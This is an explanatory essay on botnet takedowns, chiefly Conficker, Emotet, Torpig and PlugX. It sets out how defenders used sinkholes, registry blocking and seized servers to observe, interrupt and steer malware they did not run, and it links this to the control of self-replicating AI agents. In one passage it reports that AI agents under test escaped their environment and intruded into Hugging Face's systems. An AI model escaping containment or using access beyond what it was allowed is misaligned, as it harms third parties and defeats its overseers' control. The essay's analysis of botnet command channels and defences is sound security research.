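# Botnet takedowns as evidence of partial control over self-spreading software

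## What is a botnet, and what does it mean to control one from outside?

A botnet is a network of infected computers, called bots, that carry out commands from a remote operator, usually without their owners' knowledge. The operator may be a person or a group, and is not always the one who wrote the malware. Some botnets grow through email and need a victim to open something. Others grow through a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help.

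Since 2008, security companies, police forces and the organisations behind the internet's naming system have tried to break up botnets that they neither built nor ran. Conficker and Emotet are two of the best-documented targets. Conficker, a worm, appeared in late 2008, and every estimate of its size ran into the millions of computers, according to Piscitello's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010). Emotet spread through spam and infected more than 1.6 million machines, according to the US Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Defenders gained some control over both networks, although they had no authority over them and often did not know who was behind them. Their experience is relevant to replicating AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own and can set up working copies of themselves on other machines. Anyone trying to control such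 an agent without having built it would be in much the same position as the defenders who faced Conficker in 2009.

### One infection from start to finish

Special Agent Blair Newman described under oath how Emotet works in the FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021). The recipient of a spam email opens a malicious attachment or follows a link, and the malware installs itself, typically unnoticed. The malware contains a list of numerical internet addresses for dozens of servers. Roughly every fifteen minutes, the bot tries to contact each server in turn, which security staff call beaconing.

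The servers on that list were only relays. Most were hacked web servers whose owners apparently knew nothing about it. They forwarded encrypted traffic to a second tier of machines, which the operators rented, and the second tier forwarded it to a third, where the operators kept their control panels. From there, an operator could order a bot to download a newer version of Emotet or different malware, such as ransomware. The order travelled back down the tiers to the bot, which carried it out. In 2017 Emotet got into the network of a school district in North Carolina, disabled it for about two weeks and caused more than $1.4 million in losses.

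Conficker spread without email. In *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) traced how an infected computer scanned the internet for Windows machines with a particular flaw and sent each one a specially crafted request that made it download a copy of the worm. The newly infected machine then began scanning too. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 23 October 2008, about a month before the outbreak, but millions of computers did not have it.

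After infection, a bot has to find a command server, a machine where it collects orders and updates. If it cannot find one, it stays infected and whatever is already installed keeps working, but the operator can no longer give it new orders. Most attempts to break up botnets have targeted this step.

### Names, addresses and who assigns them

Every machine reachable on the internet has a numerical address, called an IP address. People mostly use domain names instead, and the domain name system (DNS) translates each name into its IP address.

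ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023) describes the chain of organisations that supplies domain names. A person who wants a name, called the registrant, buys it from a registrar, which is in effect a retailer. The registrar passes the request to a registry, which keeps the master list of names under one ending, such as .com, and publishes where to find each of them. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the system, accredits and has contracts with more than two thousand registrars. Country endings, such as .uk, have their own operators.

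Malware authors can keep control of their bots more easily by using domain names instead of fixed addresses. Once an analyst finds a fixed address in the code, networks can block it or the hosting company can switch off the server, and the operator loses contact with the bots. With a name, the operator can rent another machine and point the name at it, and every bot follows without any change to its code. Piscitello, who worked on security at ICANN, attributed Conficker's use of names to a desire to resist detection and takedown.

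But a domain name works only as long as a registry keeps it listed, so the operator now depends on the registry instead of a server. The security firm Symantec described one attempt to get around this, called fast flux, in which the address behind a name changes rapidly. This defeats address blocking but doesn't help if a defender blocks the name.

Piscitello observed in 2010 that botnet writers still seemed to prefer domain names, but Emotet used fixed addresses. It made up for the weakness of fixed addresses with dozens of relays, most of them on other people's machines, and with regular updates through which the operators could replace the list of relays.

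### Three ways of passing orders

Fixed servers are the simplest arrangement. Every bot reports to the operator through one channel or a few, and *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) notes that this also lets the operator monitor the network's state and spread. But Symantec pointed out that an operator with a single meeting point can lose the entire botnet when that server goes down.

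Changing domain names daily leaves defenders without a fixed target. A domain generation algorithm is code that gives every bot the same new list of names each day. It feeds the date into a random-number routine that always returns the same output for the same input, and turns the output into strings of letters with endings such as .com or .info. The operator runs the same code, in advance if necessary, registers one or a few of the names, and puts a file there for the bots to download. The bots try the names on the list until they reach a working server. Conficker's first version generated 250 names a day. The operator needs only one of them, while a defender who wants to shut the operator out has to block all 250, every day. But anyone can register the names the operator leaves unregistered, as Symantec also noted. A defender who has worked out the algorithm can register some and point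 them at a sinkhole, a server that receives traffic from bots trying to reach their operator.

A peer-to-peer botnet has no central command server. The operator sends a command to one or a few machines anywhere in the network, and each machine passes it to its neighbours until it has reached them all. Defenders therefore have to disable a much larger share of the machines to silence the network than in a botnet with a central server, according to *Command & Control* (2014), a review of these techniques. Bots also have difficulty finding one another. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) reports that Conficker C, a version of the Conficker worm from early 2009, scanned the internet for other infected machines, which could then send new code directly into each other's running copies of the worm.

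An author can combine these methods. Conficker C also kept a daily list of names, so defenders who closed one channel still had to deal with the other.

### Four abilities

"Control" is too coarse a word for what defenders gained over such networks, and it helps to split it into four abilities.

Observability is the ability to see where the software runs and what it does. On 21 November 2008, the day Conficker began spreading rapidly, researchers in San Diego monitoring a large block of little-used internet addresses counted 114,911 addresses scanning that block within one hour (Aben, *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, 2009).

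Interruptibility is the ability to stop the software or what it is doing. Registries that withheld the domain names on Conficker's daily list stopped its bots from collecting new files, though the worm kept running.

Steerability is the ability to change what the software does. In January 2021, police put their own file on an Emotet server, and the bots that downloaded it began contacting police servers instead of the operators' servers.

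Attributability is the ability to trace software to the people responsible for it. Microsoft could not trace Conficker to its creators in February 2009, when it offered $250,000 for information leading to their arrest and conviction.

These four definitions are working ones, and the set is not an established one. The closest published set is in OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which treats monitoring, attributability and interruptibility as separate practices but has no heading for steerability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the capacity to intervene into localising a process, observing it, and isolating or interrupting its parts. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably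 direct, modify, or shut down a model", which covers steering and stopping but not seeing or tracing.

Much of this literature assumes that the people controlling a system have some standing over it, as its developer or user does, and that the system ought to cooperate with them. For example, *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines steerability as an agent's ability "to expose and respond to human control signals", a feature that a designer adds for the user's benefit. Botnet authors instead add features to keep others from taking control. Aben described Conficker as a worm built to become a botnet under the command of whoever registered its domain names, but this overstated the registrant's control. Porras and his colleagues took the code apart and found that a bot discarded any downloaded file without the authors' digital signature. A defender who registered every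 name on the list could therefore receive connections from the bots but could not give them a program to run.

A defender may be able to observe and interrupt an attack without being able to attribute it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) says this gap exists because the evidence is divided. The victim sees the harmful actions, the accounts and the network traffic, but none of these identifies the company, session or customer behind the agent. The paper notes that victims of human attackers have the same problem.

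### What "takedown" can mean

Strictly, a takedown is a coordinated action that takes away an operator's means of commanding a botnet. People also use the word loosely for stopping the code or removing it, and any one of these three results can occur without the others.

Cutting off a botnet's operator leaves the machines infected. In February 2009, registries began working together to block Conficker's domain names. That October, the Shadowserver Foundation, a volunteer security group, estimated that about seven million systems still carried the worm. If the blocking lapsed, the operator could regain control of those machines.

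Stopping the code from spreading takes different tools, and the main one against Conficker was Microsoft's patch. It closed the flaw the first version used to get in. The second version, released about five weeks later, could also enter through shared folders with weak passwords and through removable drives, so patched computers could still be infected.

Clean-up means removing the malware from each infected machine. Conficker made this harder by turning off Windows updates and security programs, blocking the downloads that antivirus software depends on, and resetting the restore point that an owner might have used to recover the system. Members of the coalition against it published removal tools but could not make anyone use them. In the Emotet case, Newman told the court that the police file would disconnect a computer from the botnet but would not remove other malware that Emotet had already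 installed, so a password stealer, for example, could remain on the machine.

### Who the outsiders are

An outsider is anyone who did not build or deploy the software and does not run it. Perez, a law professor, argues that the phrase "kill switch" hides a distinction between the technical means of stopping a system and the authority to use them. In botnet takedowns, different bodies usually held the means and the authority.

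Security firms and researchers understood the malware best but had the least authority. They could dissect it, publish tools against it and register unclaimed domain names like any other customer. Early in 2009 a company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 of Conficker's domain names a day, at first with its own money. But they could not safely interfere with strangers' computers. US federal law punishes anyone who knowingly transmits code and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. It counts any impairment of a program or system as damage, so even a well-meant clean-up command could be covered. Microsoft, as the maker of Windows, could also send repairs to every customer who accepted its updates.

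Each registry could block domain names only under its own ending. ICANN could not block names itself, but it could bring the registries together and waive contract terms that hindered blocking. Some country registries refused to act without a court order, and Piscitello noted that even a day's delay hurts when the list of names changes daily. Internet providers could block traffic to a known command server, match an infected address to a customer, and warn that customer. When police replaced Emotet's servers with their own, the new servers recorded victims' addresses so that the victims could be notified.

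Police could seize servers only within their own borders, and Emotet's infrastructure crossed many borders. The operation against it needed authorities from eight countries, listed in Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), and the EU's police and judicial agencies coordinated it. The FBI reached American victims through servers that foreign police had taken over.

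Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a single US magistrate judge can authorise remote searches of damaged computers across the country if they are in five or more judicial districts. The Emotet warrant that Newman sought in February 2021, after three earlier ones, would last fourteen days. It let agents copy only encryption keys, server lists and routing information, and barred them from changing how the computers worked beyond what he had described. He asked for it "out of an abundance of caution", because foreign officers had planted the file and the FBI might not have needed a warrant.

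Different combinations of these bodies acted against Conficker and Emotet, with different results. Which of the four abilities did outsiders gain in each case, and why?

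## How can outsiders watch a network they do not run?

Outsiders usually gained observability before the other three abilities, mostly through sinkholes. Shadowserver defines sinkholing as taking over any resource that criminals use to control malware, which could be a domain name, an IP address or a server.

*Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) gives an unusually complete account of the procedure. For ten days in early 2009, the researchers, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, controlled Torpig, a botnet that stole bank log-ins and card numbers. A separate program, Mebroot, installed Torpig on the computers of people who visited hacked websites, and could replace it at any time.

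### Taking the operator's place

The researchers began by studying the malware's code to find out which domain names the bots would contact. Each week, every Torpig bot computed a name from the date and tried it with the endings .com, .net and .biz, in that order. If no server gave a valid answer, the bot computed a name for that day and tried the same endings. If that also failed, it tried a few names listed in its configuration file. As with Conficker, anyone who had the algorithm could work out the computed names in advance.

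Torpig's operators normally registered each weekly .com name, but they did not register all of them in advance. The researchers bought the .com and .net names for three weeks, starting on 25 January 2009, when such names cost five to ten dollars a year. They pointed the names at their own servers. From the outside, a sinkhole looks much like a criminal's command server, and people complain about it, so the researchers used two registrars and rented space from two hosting companies with a reputation for ignoring complaints. The precaution helped on 31 January, when a complaint got the .com name suspended but the bots moved on to the .net name and kept sending data.

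A Torpig bot stayed only with a server that answered in Torpig's own format, so the researchers had to do more than own the domain names. Bots that received no valid answer would have moved on to the .biz domains, which the operators already held. The researchers therefore replied to every bot with the short acknowledgement that the real server used. They could also have sent a new configuration file, perhaps an empty one that removed the list of banks to attack, but they decided against it because they could not predict the effect on, for example, a server in a hospital.

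The researchers lost control early, on 4 February, when the criminals used Mebroot, which the researchers had never controlled, to distribute a version of Torpig with a different algorithm for generating domain names. The bots then stopped contacting the domains that the researchers had bought.

### What a line in the log holds

Most sinkhole logs are simple. The sample in Shadowserver's *Sinkhole HTTP Events Report* starts with the time of the connection, the protocol, and the address and port it came from (a port is a number that distinguishes connections sharing one address). For web traffic, the log also records the page the bot requested, the name it used to find the server, and the software it identified itself as. Other fields, such as country, city, network and industry, come from looking up the address in a database afterwards, so they are only as accurate as that database.

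Some malware reveals much more. Every twenty minutes, a Torpig bot sent the infected machine's Windows version, language setting and local network address, along with the version of Torpig and an identifier computed from the hard disk. The same message contained the stolen passwords and form entries.

A sinkhole log also misses infected machines that are switched off or behind a company firewall that blocks the domain. Defenders learn even less when they can log only lookups of the domain and not the connections that follow. Shadowserver's *Sinkhole DNS Events Report* warns that the addresses in such a log belong to name servers looking up the domain for other machines, and probably not to infected machines. Sinkhole logs can include false entries too, because web crawlers and curious security researchers connect to sinkholes, as Shadowserver points out.

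Defenders also cannot learn what the operator wants from a sinkhole log, because their server has replaced the operator's and no orders pass through it. To read the orders, researchers have to run a captured copy of the malware in a closed environment and record what it receives, which on most botnets with a central server reveals nothing about the other bots. Sometimes a log allows a guess. Stone-Gross and colleagues found twelve different build codes in Torpig's messages, although the builds all behaved alike, and suspected that each code stood for a customer who paid for a share of the stolen data. Conficker's defenders lacked even that kind of clue. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, reports that members of the coalition against the worm still disagreed about its purpose after counting its bots for months.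 Some thought that the author wanted to rent the botnet out, others feared an attack on critical infrastructure, and a few suspected a diversion from other malware.

### Why an address is not a machine

Newspapers and security companies often reported the size of a botnet, which was usually estimated by counting the different addresses in a log. One source of error makes this count too high, and another makes it too low.

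Internet providers often assign a customer an address temporarily and then replace it, so one machine can appear in a log under many addresses. A household, office or company may also share one public address, so that many machines appear as one. The researchers could measure both effects in Torpig because its identifiers let them recognise a machine whatever address it used.

They first counted 180,835 identifiers. This slightly understated the number of machines, since in 2,079 cases machines with the same identifier reported different versions of Windows or other details that should not vary. Counting each combination of identifier and details gave 182,914. They then removed 40 machines whose identifiers matched the standard virtual disks that malware analysts use, and 74 that sent requests no real Torpig bot could send. That left 182,800 infected machines. Over the same ten days, 1,247,642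 addresses contacted the server, almost seven for every machine.

One computer changed its address 694 times. The ratio also varied a great deal between countries, as the figures from Stone-Gross and colleagues show:

| Country | Addresses | Machines | Addresses per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.24 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.35 |
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.90 |
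| All countries | 1,247,642 | 182,800 | 6.83 |

The United States had the most infected machines, more than twice as many as Germany, but a count of IP addresses alone would have ranked Italy and Germany as the worst affected. The number of addresses per machine depends on which internet providers the victims use, so nobody can correct another botnet's address count by dividing it by seven.

Address sharing had a smaller effect on the total, but counting addresses would still have missed more than two-thirds of the bots the researchers identified on private networks. These 9,336 bots reached the server through only 2,753 public addresses.

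The length of the count also matters, because a running total of addresses keeps rising even when a botnet is not growing. In any one hour, the number of addresses and the number of machines differed by about 1.3 per cent, because each bot called in every twenty minutes and few providers change addresses that fast. Over a day the gap was 36.5 per cent, and it kept widening after that. New addresses arrived at a steady 4,690 an hour, while three quarters of all the machines had appeared within the first two days.

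A botnet's size can mean its footprint, which is every machine infected over a period, or its live population, which is the number connected at one moment. Over the ten days, Torpig's footprint was 182,800 machines and its live population averaged about 48,500. Both figures are correct, but a report that gives one without saying which can mislead readers by a factor of nearly four.

Conficker had no identifier of this kind, and its size remained in dispute. A year after the outbreak, the Rendon Group estimated that the two early versions were on between five and thirteen million computers, using about six million addresses. The range extends below and above the address count, which makes sense if nobody knows whether changing addresses, which inflate the count, or shared addresses, which reduce it, had the greater effect. An employee of the security company F-Secure had estimated fifteen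 million at the peak, which others thought too high.

Aben's comparison of two lists of addresses from 25 January 2009 shows how much a single vantage point can miss. A sinkhole logged 1.51 million addresses, and the San Diego monitors recorded 1.27 million that were scanning for victims. Only 580,722 appeared in both. Some of the scanners had nothing to do with Conficker, and some infected machines could scan but had no working route to the sinkhole, or reached it through a proxy with a different address. Aben concluded that the number of infected machines missing from both lists could be significant. If the lists had been independent samples of one population, the standard estimate (the product of the two counts divided by the overlap) would be about 3.3 million addresses for that day. This is only a rough indication, because the lists were not independent and both included addresses from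 outside that population. But it suggests caution about any total based on one log.

Outsiders can estimate the trend in a botnet's size more reliably than its total size, provided that the counting method and the kind of machine stay much the same. The number of addresses infected with Conficker C, the later version, fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. A fall that large is hard to explain by address changes alone.

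### Who kept the Conficker logs

One university team held Torpig's data, but Conficker's came from many organisations, several of them competitors, and they had to decide who would hold it.

At first, separate companies and researchers registered some of the worm's daily names and ran their own sinkholes. F-Secure used its sinkhole to make the early estimates of the worm's spread. When the coalition, the Conficker Working Group, began registering names together, it pointed them at six sinkhole servers. In early February 2009 it decided to pool the data at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The university offered the bandwidth and several terabytes of storage, diverting them from other security projects. It did not sell antivirus software, and the Rendon Group reports that members regarded it as neutral ground, where companies could contribute data and still control access to it.

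A subgroup then managed the data's format, storage and access requests. The coalition circulated at least three reports a day on the infections, and members looked for odd changes in the figures that might reveal a new version of the worm. This made the network easier to observe, because an update that reached the bots by an unnoticed route might still change how they called in.

China stayed outside the pool. Its registry quickly agreed to block the worm's names under .cn, but it ran its own sinkhole, and attempts to exchange data with the United States caused conflict. Other disputes were commercial. Some companies restricted the use of data they supplied. Members also worried that firms would register names only to collect a list of infected companies and sell them clean-up services. Criminals could use the same list to find poorly protected computers.

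These rules protected the data but made it harder to use. An address does little to help a victim until an internet provider matches it to a customer, and most providers were outside the group of people who knew and trusted one another. At least three interviewees said, "You can't control who gets infected," and one added that a group eventually has to share information with people it does not trust. Contact with providers still went through personal acquaintances and remained patchy. In December 2009 Shadowserver began a new effort to publicise infections by network, so that each provider could look up its own.

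The Rendon Group's account rests on interviews with fifteen members of the working group, who also reviewed the draft. They were fairly critical of how the data was used, though one would expect them to judge their own work kindly. They considered the pooling of data a model for later groups, but many thought researchers had made too little use of it, and several asked whether the working group had done all it could to identify infected computers. The logs outlasted the emergency, and researchers at Delft later used them to study how countries cleaned up.

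### Watching a network that has no centre

Sinkholes work when bots contact an address that defenders can take over, and a peer-to-peer botnet has no such address. The 2013 paper *SoK*, by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, modelled these botnets as graphs and examined how well they kept analysts from counting their machines. Unlike bots that rely on a central server, peer-to-peer bots must know some of the other bots, so a defender who can use their protocol can ask them which ones they know.

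A crawler is a program that maps the connections between bots by asking each one for its list of neighbours. It starts with a few known bots, often those listed inside a captured copy of the malware, and contacts each new neighbour it learns of until no new ones turn up. Crawlers work quickly, but an operator can slow them by making each bot reveal only a few neighbours at a time.

The crawler cannot, however, contact a bot that refuses incoming connections, and most home and office computers sit behind equipment that blocks them. Only 20.2 per cent of the machines in the Torpig botnet were open to connections from the internet. If Torpig had been a peer-to-peer botnet, a crawler could have contacted only about one in five of its machines directly, though it could have learned of many others from their neighbours.

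To reach the rest, defenders plant sensors, which are machines that behave like well-connected bots. A sensor stays online and answers correctly, so real bots add it to their lists and begin to contact it. Bots behind a firewall can usually still make outgoing connections, so they appear in the sensor's log. But a sensor has to wait for bots to contact it, so it misses any that do not yet have it on their lists. It also records little about how the bots that contact it are connected to one another. Researchers who want a reasonable count therefore need both methods.

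Outsiders also have to decide which computers count as bots. The Storm botnet used an existing peer-to-peer network called Overnet, where infected and uninfected computers followed the same protocol. Some participants fed the network false entries to disrupt it, and a bug in Storm's code made its identifiers unreliable. Other researchers had documented these problems, and Stone-Gross and colleagues cite them as reasons why Storm was a poor botnet to measure.

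### One abandoned address

A sinkhole does not always require an algorithm or a coalition. Groups linked to Chinese state security have favoured PlugX, a spying tool more than fifteen years old. A 2020 variant became a worm by copying itself onto any flash drive plugged into an infected computer. Its samples contacted a single fixed address. The operators had stopped using that address by 2023, but infected computers kept contacting it.

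In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) described how their employer, the French security company Sekoia, took over the address. They probed it on the morning of 21 September 2023 and got no answer. They obtained it for seven dollars, and about a thousand requests a second came in, far more than they had planned for. Sekoia told The Record it had expected a few thousand victims, as with its usual sinkholes.

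The equipment was a cheap, small web server that passed data to a database. It limited the rate of requests, checked that each one carried the distinctive header lines that PlugX sends, and recorded the caller's address, country and network, the number of calls and the time between them. The header check removed much of the stray traffic that a simple count of connections would have included.

After six months the log held more than 2.5 million addresses from over 170 countries, but only 90,000 to 100,000 connected on any given day. Aimé and Meslay relied on the daily figure and concluded that this was "essentially a small botnet". TechRadar's *Millions of devices still connect to this dangerous malware* used the larger figure in its headline and treated addresses as devices, though the article explained why this is a mistake. This variant sends no identifier, so several computers behind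 one address look like one, and one computer with a changing address looks like several. VPNs also make the country figures unreliable. Torpig's daily address count did not closely match the number of machines online, so the PlugX figure of 90,000 to 100,000 is also an estimate, though a much better one than 2.5 million.

Infected computers with no internet connection were also hidden from observers, because they never contacted the sinkhole. The worm was designed to reach such computers by flash drive and to carry files out the same way. They may well be the ones a spy cared about most.

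Aimé and Meslay could not determine the worm's purpose from the log either. Many of the infections were in countries where China had invested in ports and railways, and they considered whether the worm had been used to protect those investments. They thought it was hard to tell, since China invests almost everywhere and the worm had been spreading for four years. They also left open whether the worm had started from one computer or several.

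### Holding what the victims lost

Any sinkhole gives its owner a list of people with infected computers, none of whom agreed to be on it. The owner of the Torpig sinkhole also received the data the malware stole, which in ten days included 1,660 card numbers and log-ins for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions. Thirty of the card numbers came from one victim, who worked from home for a call centre and had been typing in customers' details. Those customers' own computers may not have been infected.

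Stone-Gross and colleagues decided in advance to run the sinkhole in a way that minimised harm to victims and to collect enough information to notify them. They encrypted the recorded traffic and deleted each file from the rented servers after downloading it, so that an intruder would find no past data there. They passed information to internet providers and US agencies, including the FBI. They described notifying 410 institutions as a monumental effort.

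Keeping everything is defensible, because a bank can do little without knowing which accounts are affected. The researchers then ran a cracking program on 173,686 of the passwords to see how strong they were, and recovered more than 40 per cent in under 75 minutes. This is harder to justify because, although it produced a useful finding about how badly people choose passwords, neither of the two rules required it and the researchers had not asked the passwords' owners.

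The PlugX log held no stolen passwords, but it was still sensitive because it listed machines that someone else might take over. This variant's encryption was weak, and a bot would take orders from anyone who controlled the address or could intercept its traffic. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for the logs when Sekoia offered its data, and some also wanted the infection deleted. Deletion raises questions of authority that logging does not. Senki's *PlugX Infections* describes a narrower way of sharing that Shadowserver worked on with Sekoia. Network owners receive the details of infected computers inside their own networks and are then responsible for finding the machines.

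## How was Conficker cut off from its author?

Once defenders pointed a domain name at a sinkhole, Conficker's author could no longer use it. At first researchers registered names mainly to count infected computers. By February 2009 they wanted to hold every name on the worm's list each day, so that no bot could collect new code. They came close, and the author spent the next two months finding ways around them. The Rendon Group wrote of "the author" in the singular, although nobody knew how many people were involved.

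### Five hundred names a day

The first version, Conficker A, began trying domain names on 26 November 2008, five days after the outbreak. Porras and colleagues found that each name was a random string of five to eleven letters followed by .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz. The bot got the date from a large website such as Google or Yahoo, so a wrong clock on the infected computer made no difference. It went through the whole list every three hours. It also tried to download a fake antivirus program from one fixed address.

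Conficker B followed on 29 December and began trying domain names on 1 January. It went through its list every two hours and added the endings .cn, .ws and .cc. Its names did not overlap with A's, so the defenders now faced 500 a day. The author also gave Conficker B its own copy of a file that matched internet addresses to countries. Conficker A had depended on a copy on a public website, and it spread less well after that file moved.

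Registering 500 domain names a day at retail prices would have cost thousands of dollars a day for as long as the worm lasted, according to a Microsoft security report excerpted in CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response*. The defenders knew they could run out of money, because the security firm FireEye had done so within weeks when it used the same tactic against another botnet, Srizbi. On 28 January Support Intelligence, the company that was buying most of the names, asked ICANN for help with the fees. Symantec, Kaspersky and the registrar eNom had begun to contribute, but Piscitello reports that Neustar, which ran the .biz registry, recognised the method as "fundamentally unsustainable".

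Registries could block the names far more cheaply than researchers could buy them. In late January, T. J. Campana of Microsoft asked Rodney Joffe of Neustar to block the .biz names, and Joffe asked ICANN to waive its mandatory fees on them. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed and later waived the fees on all Conficker names.

On 3 February ICANN's managers, the FBI, several researchers and the main registries met in Atlanta, where a conference on domain name system security was taking place. Three companies, Verisign, Neustar and Afilias, ran all five of the domain endings that Conficker A used. If the worm chose its endings evenly, those companies could together block about four-fifths of the combined daily list. ICANN's staff took on contacting the registries for country endings.

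The meeting produced a technically simple routine. Researchers computed the coming lists of domain names and sent each registry its share, and the registry blocked the names or pointed them at a sinkhole. On 12 February, when Microsoft publicly announced the Conficker Working Group, its members held every name for the next ten days. Kaspersky had also worked out a year's worth of names with OpenDNS, a service that looks up domain names for its users, and OpenDNS pointed those names at the sinkholes too. A bot on an OpenDNS customer's machine would therefore not reach the author's server even if he had registered one of the names.

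### The author's reply

Four days after the announcement, a modified version of B, usually called B++, appeared that could update without any of the listed names. According to *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009), another machine could attack the bot through the original Windows flaw and send it a web address. The bot would then fetch a program from that address and run it if it carried the author's signature.

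Conficker C was a much bigger change. Porras and his colleagues estimated that it left as little as 15 per cent of B's code untouched, and they dated its release to the evening of 4 March, Californian time. The working group learned of it when one member's honeypot, a computer left open to infection so that researchers can study what arrives, received an unfamiliar file. (Microsoft called this version D, and some accounts of the episode follow Microsoft.)

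From 1 April, each C machine would compute 50,000 names a day, with 116 endings under 110 top-level domains, nearly all of them country domains. It would choose 500 names at random and try each once. If several names led to the same internet address, it would contact that address only once, even if a sinkhole had put thousands of names there. Several members of the working group thought that C's peer-to-peer channel was the real threat, and that the author had lengthened the list mainly to use up the defenders' time.

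Conficker C could not spread to clean computers. It could only replace an earlier version on an infected machine, and the author still needed the domain names that A or B contacted to deliver it. If the working group had kept control of all those names, C would have stayed rare.

The Conficker Working Group's blocking sometimes failed. Some machines upgraded on 5 March, and more did on 10 and 17 March, when the working group failed to register two names that it should have held. Elsewhere in its history, the Rendon Group puts the number of missed names at three, and its timeline records many upgrades on 15 March. Neither number explains the upgrades of 5 March, which Porras and his colleagues believed had come through names that the working group had reportedly blocked. The list of known mistakes is therefore probably incomplete.

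Nearly a million computers eventually moved to version C. Porras and his colleagues had estimated that fewer than one million live machines ran A and fewer than three million ran B, which suggests that the author converted about a quarter of them, though the counts may not be strictly comparable. "We've lost the battle from a/b to c," one member wrote to the group on 19 March. That was too pessimistic, since most of the A and B machines had not changed.

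### What a longer list does to the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that the defenders have a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing each name, independently of the others. The chance of getting through a day without a miss is then 0.9999 raised to the power of the number of names on the list.

| Names to block each day | Average misses per day | Chance of a day with no miss | Chance of 30 days with no miss |
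|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (A or B alone) | 0.025 | 97.5% | 47% |
| 500 (A and B together) | 0.05 | 95.1% | 22% |
| 50,000 (C) | 5 | 0.7% | practically none |

The illustrative error rate is close to the real one. Between 12 February and 17 March the group had about 17,000 A and B names to hold, and it is known to have missed two or three, or one in every 6,000 to 8,500. That is a low rate for people who mostly did this work at night and at weekends, around other jobs. Even so, the group was more likely than not to miss a name within a month.

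Real errors are not independent. The group's misses came largely from individual mistakes in generating the list, and one mistake can leave out several names at once. For the same average number of misses, there would be more days with no misses than the table shows, and some days with many more.

A domain name that defenders missed was less useful to the author with Conficker C than with A or B. An A or B machine tried every name on its list, so one missed name could reach nearly all the machines online that day. A C machine tried 500 names out of 50,000, so one missed name would reach about 1 per cent of C machines, or 10,000 in a population of a million. A likely reason for the 500-name limit, given in Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009), is that a single server could collapse under visits from three million bots.

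Symantec estimated that an author who registered one name a day would reach a third of the machines directly within a month. Thirty daily shares of 1 per cent add up to roughly that figure, but some machines would be reached more than once, and allowing for this gives 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰). With five names a day, the average number of misses in the table, the author would reach 78 per cent. Machines that had the new file could also pass it to their peers, so the actual figures would have been higher.

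A registry that refused to help was more dangerous than a few scattered mistakes. Spread evenly, 50,000 names a day over 116 endings come to about 430 for each ending. If one registry had blocked none of its share, the author could have reached half of all C machines in a day by buying 69 names there, and nearly 99 per cent by buying all 430, assuming the registry sold them quickly and nobody shut them down the same day. The working group ran automated checks that flagged any listed name still open so that members could monitor it.

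### A hundred registries in three weeks

The group had less than three weeks to bring in the country registries, and ICANN had never tried to contact all of them in an emergency. Some of its contact details were wrong or led to people with no power to act. Staff sent out a briefing, the "go pack", that explained the threat and what each registry needed to do. There were a few shortcuts, such as Afilias, which managed the domains of about a dozen countries, including India, Honduras and Belize.

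Some other registries insisted on a court order, and a few said that blocking the names would break their own country's rules. One accused ICANN of threatening it, which the Rendon Group attributed to a misunderstanding. According to Microsoft's report, ICANN had won the cooperation of all 110 top-level domains by 1 April. But Piscitello, who worked at ICANN, and the Rendon Group both describe registries that refused to cooperate. Their accounts are more believable on this point because they record the refusals in some detail.

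Growth also made the working group harder to run. By late March at least 300 people were on its mailing list, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into smaller teams with their own lists, and a core of about a dozen people made the main decisions. Members welcomed the change, but several, including some leaders, lost track of the effort as a whole.

Every registry also had to check its share of the list for collisions, names the worm had generated by chance that somebody already owned. On 2 March analysts at the security company Sophos warned that infected computers would try to contact a name belonging to Southwest Airlines on 13 March. Millions of machines connecting at once could have slowed or crashed the airline's website. Southwest pointed the name at one of the working group's sinkholes the next day. C made collisions more common because it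 generated two hundred times as many names as A or B.

When a name Conficker generated was already registered (a collision), the registrar or registry took the site down if the group's members could not confirm that it was legitimate. Their suspicions were often right, and a surprising number of the sites were spreading other malware. In a few cases the group shut down a legitimate site and restored it quickly after the owner complained. Owners could appeal only to the people who had removed their sites. Some analysts said that China took over names that belonged to other people without checking them first. The Rendon Group thought the overall error rate surprisingly low and defended the takedowns as essential, but it acknowledged that no regulator had overseen them.

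### A quiet day, then a new payload

Newspapers treated 1 April as the day Conficker would strike. *Conficker worm digs in around the world* (Chapman, 2009) quoted Paul Ferguson of the security company Trend Micro as saying that "planes are not going to fall out of the sky". Nothing unusual happened that day.

The Rendon Group says that the defenders blocked all of C's domain names that day. This is hard to reconcile with the refusal of some registries to act, and Piscitello writes that his colleagues had doubted beforehand that every registry would take part in time. In any case, one quiet day was weak evidence that the defence had worked. The bots were only due to start looking for updates on 1 April, and a sensible author would have waited until fewer people were watching. The working group had expected a quiet day and had worried that the public would stop paying attention afterwards.

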